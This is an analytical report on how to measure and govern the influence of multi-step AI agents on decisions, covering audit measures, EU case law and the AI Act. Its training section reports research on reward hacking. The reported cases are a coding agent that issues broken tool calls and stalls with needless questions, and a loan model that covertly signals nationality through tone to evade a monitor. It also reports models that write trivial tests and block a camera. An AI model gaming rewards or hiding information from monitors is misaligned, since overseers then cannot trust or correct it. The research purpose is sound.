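When several components produce an outcome jointly, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of influences. The proposed score measures how much of that network an auditor can recover, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how much each person or component influenced the outcome. In the supplier example, an auditor might trace every search and draft back to the director who requested the recommendation, although the director never compared the suppliers.

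### Authority, autonomy and accountability

Engin and Hand propose a broader approach called dimensional governance, which would track an AI system along three dimensions: decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system operates without people) and accountability (who answers for the result). As the system changes or people rely on it more, its position on these dimensions changes, and crossing a threshold should bring different oversight.

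One threshold comes when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another comes when a system moves from making recommendations to making decisions. Engin and Hand compare these thresholds to credit scoring, where lenders keep a continuous score but change the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes.

Engin and Hand suggest components for each dimension of the framework, such as final approval and the ability to override for decision authority. They don't specify how to weight the components, and they acknowledge that validated measures remain future work. The choice of components can change who appears to hold authority. The packaging signatory has both final approval and the ability to override, so a score based on those powers would place authority with the signatory, while one based on actual overrides might place it with the agent.

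*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a numerical measure by giving each task an autonomy score based on delegation to the agent, consultation and collaboration. The paper distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them.

They tested the score in a simulated supply chain, where it was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies further up the chain and harmed those nearer the customer. An independent agent can be good or bad at its job, so neither a weak nor a strong link to costs would show whether the score measures an agent's influence over decisions.

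### The candidates side by side

| Measure | What it needs | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment profile | Many faithful reruns from each step | Chance of the eventual outcome after each step | A director's instruction and a forgotten default can look identical |
| Option-removal rate | A list of the available options | Share removed before a person looks | Good filtering raises it, and a slanted memo can leave it at zero |
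| Overturn rate | Recommendations and final decisions | Share of recommendations that people reject | Good advice and inattention both lower it |
| Douer and Meyer's human share | Many comparable decisions with stable behaviour | Uncertainty about the outcome that the automation doesn't explain | Random refusals count as contribution |
| Nian and colleagues' completeness and depth | Records, and the true chains to check them against | Links that an auditor can recover | A complete chain can include people with no real influence |
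| Engin and Hand's three dimensions | Agreed components, weights and thresholds | Position on authority, autonomy and accountability | Formal powers can hide who decides in practice |
| Trumpler and colleagues' autonomy score | Data on delegation, consultation and collaboration | How independently an agent performs a task | An independent agent may have little effect on the outcome |

Combining the overturn rate with blind second opinions is probably the most practical choice for an organisation that wants to start now. It requires no reruns and addresses whether people would have chosen differently without the agent, which the supplier example leaves open. Commitment profiles seem better suited to investigating a few important cases.

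### What a valid measure would predict

A valid measure should predict how often the outcome would change if a person chose from the original material before seeing the agent's work. A company could test this by scoring a random sample of purchases, then having a buyer choose from the bids for each one without seeing the memo. If the measure works, the buyer's choice should differ from the signed contract more often when the agent's score is high. Detecting a difference between 20 per cent of choices changing and 10 per cent would take about 200 high-scoring purchases and 200 low-scoring ones.

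Some of those differences would arise only because buyers disagree with one another. The company could measure how often that happens by adding a second blind buyer for each purchase. It could also randomly assign agents to favour A or B, as the trial with statistics practitioners did for analytical choices. The final contract should match the assigned option much more often in the kinds of purchase that score high.

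The score should be low when a person made the choice. If a director compares the bids, decides that price matters most and tells the agent to apply that rule, A may win every time and nobody may ever overturn a memo. A measure that assigns most of the authority to the agent in this case is wrong, because the agent was following the director's rule. The score also shouldn't change just because the software records one ranking as three separate steps.

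To prevent a bad purchase, the company needs the score before anyone signs. A commitment profile uses the eventual outcome, which nobody knows at that point, so the company could calculate it for the supplier the memo recommends instead. Whenever that supplier's chance was already close to 100 per cent and no person had compared the alternatives, the company could send the original bids to a blind buyer.

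## When the law treats a preparatory step as the decision

Courts and regulators sometimes have to determine which step in a process counts as the decision, because the person affected wants to challenge it and each participant says another made it. They have done this in disputes over loans, dismissals, taxes and roads. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, but European officials have begun to apply one of them to agents directly.

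### A credit score and the bank that relied on it

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

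The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The case reached the Court of Justice after the data protection commissioner for Hesse rejected OQ's complaint and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case.

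The Court found that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

This changes the effect of human review at the bank. If an employee had reviewed and signed the refusal, it might have fallen outside Article 22, because it would no longer have been solely automated. But SCHUFA calculates the score without human review, and a later signature at the bank doesn't change that.

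SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared a decision for someone else to make. The Court replied that this reading would leave a gap in protection, because OQ would be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic, because it would have made no automated decision. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

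Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation, which that court seriously doubted.

### How much reliance is enough

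The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question. The Court of Justice adopted it without setting a threshold, so a lender that follows low scores 80 per cent of the time can't tell from the judgment whether it "draws strongly" on them.

Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, argue for a narrow reading in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, under which a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders also give significant weight to other factors. They consider the judgment's factual premise questionable because, in their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

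But a contract is weak evidence of what a bank does. A bank can collect payslips and employment records, as its contract requires, and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

A better argument for caution is that the judgment doesn't require a court to distinguish between two banks that refuse low scorers in almost all cases, even if the score affects far fewer outcomes at one of them. Suppose one bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score changed five outcomes. Another bank refuses the same 95 without looking at anything except the score.

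The same ambiguity makes a low overturn rate a poor measure of an agent's authority. It may matter less under Article 22, because the article serves a different purpose. OQ needed to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score whether or not the score was accurate. If she had to prove what the bank would have done without the score, she would need access to the bank's other files, which she didn't have.

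### Enforcement in Austria and Hamburg

The first notable enforcement case came in 2025, according to the privacy law blog datenschutz notizen. A consumer in Austria applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

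The authority found two automated decisions in this chain, the score and the rejection that followed, but only the rejection had a valid legal basis. It accepted that the supplier's automated screening was necessary for entering into a contract, though it reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer and no other exception applied, so its scoring was unlawful. The authority prohibited it from using the consumer's data without consent to calculate scores for automated decisions.

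Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its automated rejections of credit card applications. When customers asked for reasons, the company answered with boilerplate. datenschutz notizen presents the fine as another application of the SCHUFA principles, but the rejections themselves were plainly automated, so the authority didn't need to treat a preparatory score as the decision.

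Neither case had a person at the end of the chain, so they don't settle what happens when a manager reads an agent's recommendations and signs 98 out of every 100.

The SCHUFA reasoning may also be weaker when one organisation runs the whole chain. The Court based its argument about a gap on a three-party situation in which the bank lacked information that the agency held. An employer that runs its own recruitment agent has both the agent's records and the final say, so it could at least try to explain the result. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts may be able to distinguish cases without such a gap. But the Court reached its conclusion from the wording of Article 22 before it turned to the gap, and that part of the reasoning doesn't depend on the number of parties.

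### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The GDPR ruling depended on how banks used a score. The EU's AI Act instead classifies systems in advance by their intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits and examining asylum claims. Systems for these uses must meet requirements on records, accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6(3) exempts some of them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out the four conditions, any one of which is enough:

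- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work, can never use the exemption. Providers assess whether their own systems qualify. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified registration for exempt systems but still requires providers to register them and document the assessment.

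The AI Act makes preparatory work a reason for exemption, whereas SCHUFA could not escape Article 22 by calling its score preparatory. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission interprets "preparatory" narrowly under the Act. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. Searching, indexing and supplying general legal references can qualify, but a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case can't. A credit score for a named person would fail that test, and it would also count as profiling.

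The supplier example falls outside these rules because Annex III doesn't list buying packaging. Suppose instead that A and B are applicants for a job, and an agent prepares the employer's choice in the same four steps. Applied to each step separately, the draft would probably give these results:

| Step | Exempt by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve and index all applications | Probably | It organises material without evaluating anyone |
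| Rank the applicants | No | A ranking is a value judgement, and this one involves profiling |
| Draft a memo recommending one applicant | No | It gives a specific recommendation |
| Put the memo into the company's standard layout | Probably | It changes only how the material is presented |

If the agent also chose the headline and the question the manager answers, its framing would be harder to exempt, because those choices can affect the outcome.

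### Whether a chain of exempt steps is exempt

The European Commission's draft covers the possibility that a provider divides the work so that every component qualifies for the exemption. When several systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system, and the components lose any exemptions they would have had separately. The draft applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

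A component can remain exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. An agent's search would rarely meet that condition, because every later step uses its results. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), from the law firm Freshfields, similarly advises that modular and agentic designs can't be used to avoid the high-risk rules.

The draft is inconsistent about how far this goes. One paragraph removes the exemption when joint outputs materially influence a decision. A later one also removes it where a system is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without clearly requiring any influence. Read literally, that would make a duplicate detector high-risk if a recruitment agent used it, even if it never affected anyone's chances. The narrower reading better fits the Act's focus on risk.

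Classification by intended purpose also doesn't deal well with a tool's mistakes. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that files visa documents into folders can be exempt as long as it doesn't "filter out or hide documents". This condition is easier to apply to a tool designed to hide documents than to one that occasionally misses a document by mistake, even though the official doesn't see the document in either case.

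The AI Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, but suppose an EU country used two tools like those the Home Office uses for asylum claims. The first, which searches general country information, resembles the Commission's example of a preparatory system. The second, which summarises interviews, is less likely to qualify because it deals with the facts of an individual case. If the summary omits the brother who organised a strike, it also affects what the official searches for. But no software connects the tools, and the official carries that information from one to the other. The draft doesn't make clear whether two tools bought separately and used by the same official count as a combined system.

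Responsibility can also shift to whoever assembles the chain. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes an existing system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that buys a general search tool and builds it into a recruitment agent might therefore take on duties the tool's original provider never had.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

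### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than those used in critical infrastructure. The organisation has to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

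The duties that would produce the evidence for such an explanation take effect later. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed this duty and the duty to keep technical documentation to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing missing standards and unprepared national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

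As Mahale points out, this leaves 16 months in which people can request explanations but providers have no duty under the Act to keep the logs that could support them. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in January 2027 because its agent's search missed her second application form. The employer has the agent's memo, which ranks her ninth for lack of experience, but no record of the search. It can honestly give her that reason, but it can't tell her that the agent never saw half of her experience.

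The right itself may also be uncertain during this period. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, but the postponement covers the Act's entire section on classification, including Article 6. An employer could therefore argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment and that lawmakers left Article 86 in force. The applicant's reading gives the right some effect, but the employer's fits the structure of the Act, in which Article 6 makes the listed systems high-risk.

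The GDPR partly fills this gap. Where its Article 22 applies, the person affected can already ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, which is what OQ wanted from SCHUFA. But if a human made a real decision after reading the agent's output, Article 22 may not apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act would be more useful.

Some systems will remain without logs for longer. The Act exempts systems on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. The July regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030. An applicant for public benefits could therefore have a right to an explanation several years before the authority's system has to keep the necessary records.

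Logs alone won't be enough, because finding the step that settled an outcome may require rerunning the agent. Mahale argues that the records the Act currently requires wouldn't show which causal question an explanation answered.

### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. This duty also now starts in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

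The article doesn't specify the level at which oversight must happen. "Output" could mean each search result, the ranking or the final memo. An employer might have someone approve every step, review the complete run or check only the final choice, and could argue in each case that it met the requirement. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could object to a poor choice on that basis, but the requirement doesn't specify which option the employer should choose.

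Article 14 is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data: two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Recruitment has no equivalent rule, so a manager who can reject every memo may appear to provide oversight without ever comparing A with B. The duty to guard against over-reliance is probably the best argument against accepting this as oversight, because a manager who sees only the memo has little information to correct it with.

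Under the European Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. The reviewer's role can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but the provider still has to show that the system meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3). The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements themselves, which could address the level of oversight.

### Three older ways of looking through separate steps

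In US employment law, the "cat's paw" rule can make an employer liable when a biased supervisor gets an unbiased superior to penalize an employee. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, had supervisors who were hostile to his military duties. A human resources executive who didn't share that hostility dismissed him, relying partly on their accusations. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor's act is motivated by such hostility, is intended to cause a dismissal or similar penalty, and is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of it. The executive's own review didn't automatically protect the hospital, because a review that relies on a biased supervisor's facts leaves part of the investigation to that supervisor.

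Under the step transaction doctrine in American tax law, courts treat formally separate steps as one transaction. They use three main tests. Under the strictest, a binding commitment to take the later steps must have existed when the first one began. Under the "end result" test, the steps must have been parts of a single plan to reach a particular result. Under the "interdependence" test, the earlier steps must have been pointless without the later ones. An agent's search, ranking and memo would easily meet the interdependence test. They would meet the end result test if the intended result was "a recommendation", but not if it was "a contract for supplier A", because nobody had planned that.

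Environmental law bars developers from splitting a large project into small ones to avoid review. In a 2008 case about Madrid's ring road, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must consider the cumulative effect of separate projects and can't exempt all of them from assessment if together they are likely to have significant environmental effects. A city could therefore need an assessment for ten short stretches of road even if none would need one alone. US law has had a similar rule against splitting connected projects, although a 2025 Supreme Court decision gave agencies considerable freedom to decide where a project ends.

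### Influence, intent and liability

In all of these areas, how much a step influenced the outcome can matter more than what the participants called it or who signed last. The court that ruled on the cancelled humanities grants reasoned similarly when it looked past the agency's acting chair to the people who had actually chosen the grants. But the tests differ in what someone has to prove and who is liable:

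| Test | What has to be shown | Does anyone need a bad motive? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | A later decision draws strongly on an automated score | No | The company that produced the score, and possibly the one that used it |
| Draft AI Act guidelines | Joint outputs materially influence a decision in a listed use | No, but the provider must have intended that use | Mainly the provider |
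| Cat's paw | A biased act was a proximate cause of the penalty | Yes | The employer |
| Step transaction | The steps were committed, planned or interdependent | No, though a common plan can matter | The taxpayer |
| Project splitting | The combined effects are likely to be significant | No | The authority, while the developer may lose its permit |

The cat's paw rule is a poor fit for most agent chains because it requires a motive. If an agent's ranking favours A because A's name appears first in a database, there is no hostile supervisor behind it. The rule would fit if a manager set up the agent to screen out reservists and an unsuspecting executive signed its recommendations.

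The evidence available depends on when the legal test is applied. An applicant under the SCHUFA test can point to what banks have done with low scores, and an employee can question witnesses about a dismissal. An authority assessing a road or a provider classifying an AI system has to predict its effects. A prediction can prevent harm, but it can miss a habit that develops later, such as managers gradually coming to read only the memo.

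The SCHUFA test has a further weakness when several steps share the influence. In the recruitment version of the supplier example, suppose a different company supplies each of the four steps and every step favours A. As before, reversing any one step wouldn't change the result, so each company can deny that its output played a determining role. Applicant B would face much the same gap as OQ did, but with four companies instead of one.

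A court could avoid that result by treating the final memo like OQ's score, as something the manager draws strongly on. This would work if one company ran the whole agent and could explain the memo. But if the four companies kept their methods secret from one another, the company that produced the memo might know no more about the ranking than OQ's bank knew about her score. The rule on splitting projects and the Commission's draft address this problem more directly, because under both the combined effect counts even if no single part was decisive.

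## Training experiments: rewarding steps or rewarding results

Besides letting an agent proceed, an approval can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Whether approvals go to steps or results then affects what the next version of the agent tends to do.

Some companies already train on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code-completion model that learned from which suggestions programmers accepted and rejected. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes similar training for a coding agent. Users kept slightly more of the agent's edits after training, but it also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. So part of the feedback loop that Mitchell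 and colleagues worried about exists, although these posts don't show that tired users distort it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward on math problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer, and process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often each approach led to a wrong answer, and how often solutions with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

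The wrong-answer rates were similar, at 23.5 per cent for a model trained on final answers and 22.3 per cent for one that imitated people's written solutions, but faulty reasoning was much more common with answer-based training. With the best methods of each kind, 12.4 per cent of the answer-trained model's solutions with correct final answers contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8 per cent under process supervision. One model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total. The faulty-step rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent figure would be 2.1 per cent if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8 per cent if one objection were enough.

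*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The researchers trained reward models, which score solutions, and used them to pick the best of many solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model trained on about 800,000 human labels of single steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. These two models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better when smaller models were trained on the same solutions.

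Lightman and colleagues never used these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step labels produce models that judge mathematical solutions better, but not that rewarding steps produces better agents.

Their reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so four steps at 95 per cent each give a score of 81 per cent. That makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. But the run that chose supplier A would get a high score, because all four of its steps are defensible and multiplying their scores doesn't compare A with B.

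### From sums to agents

Researchers have since built step scorers for agents, whose steps are harder to judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action isn't clear-cut, so trainers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. A step score can therefore be an indirect measure of the result.

Training on results alone can also teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was rewarded only for judging correctly whether a whole solution was right, yet it also became better at checking single steps. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found something similar with a reward model trained on final answers, which agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. They warned that this may be specific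 to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers, whereas a manipulative sales pitch might earn excellent ratings.

Step scores also have practical problems. Human labels are expensive, and *TRCA* (2026) notes that automatic ones often require many reruns. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a learned step scorer can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better.

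### How MONA removes a reason to plan ahead

Rewarding every step doesn't by itself stop an agent from learning to combine steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn to give up a little reward now for a larger one later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a training method that doesn't credit an action with later rewards, called *MONA*, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

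At step *i*, ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᵢ + the expected total of *r*ᵢ₊₁, *r*ᵢ₊₂ and all later rewards.

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward and *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

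One test closely resembles the chains in this report. A language model reads a loan application, summarises it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow pointed to the same decision only 70 per cent of the time. The model scored 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3) if it ignored nationality, but 1 if it used it. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

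Under ordinary training, a summary that covertly conveyed the applicant's nationality could raise the later reward by 0.6. The model learned to do this through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. The monitor almost never flagged these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's decisions became much less accurate, which confirmed that the summaries were conveying nationality.

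Under MONA, the summary earned only the monitor's score. A neutral summary and a slanted one scored about the same, so training gave the model no reason to slant it. The model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA prevented the trick with the same rewards and the same monitor as the other version, even though that monitor couldn't detect the trick.

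The other two environments gave similar results:

- **Writing code.** A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
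- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when a box went in, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that the agent did this in 91.5 per cent of runs after ordinary training and in none after MONA.

### What the method costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still catch and fix most misbehaviour in other ways. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from earning undeserved reward in a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer.

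Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the overseer's estimates match the true future value of each action under that strategy. Real overseers are less reliable, so Heath replaced the perfect estimates in the camera game with estimates from simple trained classifiers. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect estimates. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to cheat, so the lack of camera blocking is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once.

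One way to improve an overseer's foresight is to show them what would happen. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an AI's output can mislead people who try to predict its consequences. They showed raters plausible simulated outcomes before asking for feedback. In shopping, restaurant and course advice, models trained on this feedback were better aligned than models trained on ordinary human feedback.

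But Farquhar and colleagues found a danger in this approach. In the loan test, they based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries to sway that model, and nationality affected decisions again. Basing approval on outcomes can correct an overseer's poor foresight, but it also lets the agent gain approval by manipulating those outcomes. Simulated late deliveries could show a packaging buyer why reliability matters, but only if the simulation represents the suppliers fairly.

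### MONA in the supplier example

MONA would help if a company trained its purchasing agent by rewarding it for signatures. In an invented example, signatories accept 95 per cent of memos for supplier A and 80 per cent of those for supplier B, because a saving is easier to defend. The agent earns 1 for a signature and 0 for a refusal, and it receives this reward after the framing step. In the table, training is assumed to work perfectly and the agent to break ties at random.

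| Training | Chance that the memo recommends A |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Ordinary, rewarded for signatures | 100% |
| MONA, overseer scores both options equally at every step | 50% |
| MONA, overseer slightly prefers the first option at every step | 100% |

With ordinary training, the agent learns to search past purchases and sort by cost because these steps lead to memos that people sign. In the third row, MONA removes this incentive from retrieval, ranking and drafting, so the choices at those steps stay random. Only framing is still rewarded when a person signs the memo. Framing can change the recommendation to A only when exactly two of the three earlier steps took their first option. Rewarding it raises A's chance from 31 to 50 per cent.

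The last row shows the more serious problem. An overseer who finds past purchases a little more trustworthy, cost a little easier to compare and savings a little clearer will give the first option a slightly higher score each time. Training favours the higher score however small the margin, so the agent takes that option every time. This happens because the overseer didn't foresee that four small preferences would decide between price and reliability, not because the agent has learned to combine steps or mislead anyone.

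An overseer who knew about last winter's late deliveries could score the steps differently, and MONA would then teach the agent to protect supply. The method therefore relies on the overseer for foresight. In the loan test, the researchers knew in advance that nationality should play no part, but nobody has told the packaging overseer whether price should come before reliability.

### Spreading one verdict over many steps

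Much agent training takes the opposite approach to MONA, judging the whole run first and then working out which steps deserve the credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, developed a method for tasks with no automatic check of success. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task six times.
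2. A judge, in this case GPT-5.4, writes pass-or-fail criteria from the task and the attempts. The judge marks every attempt and names the steps responsible for each mark. The method then drops any criterion that no attempt failed.
3. Each attempt's reward is (passes − fails) / (passes + fails). Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely in future, and the others less likely.
4. Each step gets a quality score, which is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. In a good attempt, steps receive credit in proportion to this score. In a bad attempt, they receive blame in proportion to 1 minus the score.

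Suppose a good attempt has four steps. The judge cites the first for two passes, the second for a pass and a fail, the third for one fail, and the fourth for nothing. The first three steps get quality scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The fourth gets 0.5, the average of the other three, because it wasn't cited. The first step therefore receives half the credit, the second and fourth a quarter each, and the third none. The total credit is the same as if every part of the attempt had received an equal share, and a step earns no extra credit for being long.

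Gandhi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They then tested it on new AppWorld tasks and on a banking benchmark it hadn't trained on:

| Training | Standard app tasks | Harder app tasks | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Reward from automatic tests of the result | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed criteria, equal credit | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
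| Fixed criteria, credit by step | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Task-specific criteria, equal credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Task-specific criteria, credit by step (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Crediting steps helped most when the criteria were specific to the task. With fixed criteria, it slightly lowered two of the three scores. Some differences are tiny, since 0.7 points on the banking test is less than one task out of 97. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results would vary if they repeated the training.

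DRACO beat training on actual results by 5.3 points on the standard tasks, but some of that lead may have come from its judge rather than from rewarding steps. The judge was a frontier model, whose judgments could convey knowledge that a pass-or-fail result can't. When Qwen judged its own attempts, the lead shrank to 1.1 points.

Better scores also don't show that the credit went to the right steps, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. Their judge labels steps as responsible from a finished run, without rerunning anything. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge only to propose which part of the run to examine, then estimates how much that part mattered by generating new continuations.

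In the supplier example, DRACO might give the agent nothing to learn from. If all six attempts searched and ranked sensibly, they would pass every criterion for those steps, and DRACO would drop those criteria. A criterion requiring the memo to compare A with B would be more useful. But if an attempt failed it, the judge would have to attribute the failure to particular steps, even though none of them was supposed to make that comparison.

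### One overseer in training, many reviewers at work

In the MONA and DRACO experiments, a fixed procedure scored every run, and fatigue didn't affect the scores. An office might have four reviewers with different standards, each seeing only one step. An agent trained on their approvals would learn to satisfy each reviewer separately. None of the reviewers would be estimating a step's long-term value, the estimate that makes short-sighted training useful in MONA.

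Their approvals might also teach the agent very little. If reviewers approve nearly every step, as Claude Code users do, a good step and a mediocre one usually earn the same reward. Rejections are more informative, but the agent may learn to avoid whatever irritates reviewers, as the coding agent did when it asked unnecessary questions.

Most of these experiments also had a right answer to measure against, such as a correct sum or a completed app task, so they can't show whether a training method leads to better choices when informed people disagree about the goal. They don't follow the people who use the agent either. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that feedback on single responses misses effects that develop over months, which could include a buyer forgetting how to compare bids.

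A more direct experiment would train two copies of a purchasing agent, one on approvals from reviewers who each see a single step and the other on scores from an overseer who sees the whole task. Buyers who hadn't seen either agent's work would then choose from the same bids. If the first agent's recommendations differed from the buyers' choices more often than the second's did, that would be evidence that approving steps separately had taught it a preference nobody intended.

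## Should approval attach to steps, trajectories or final effects

An organisation can require approval for each step an agent takes, for the whole trajectory, or for the final effect. The choice determines what the approver sees, when they see it, what they permit and how long they spend on it. It also affects whether anyone has a chance to notice that several sensible steps have together decided an outcome.

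### Stopping a bad action early

Approving each step lets a person stop a harmful action, such as deleting a database, before it happens. Someone who reviews only the finished work would find the database already gone. The approver also has to understand only one action at a time.

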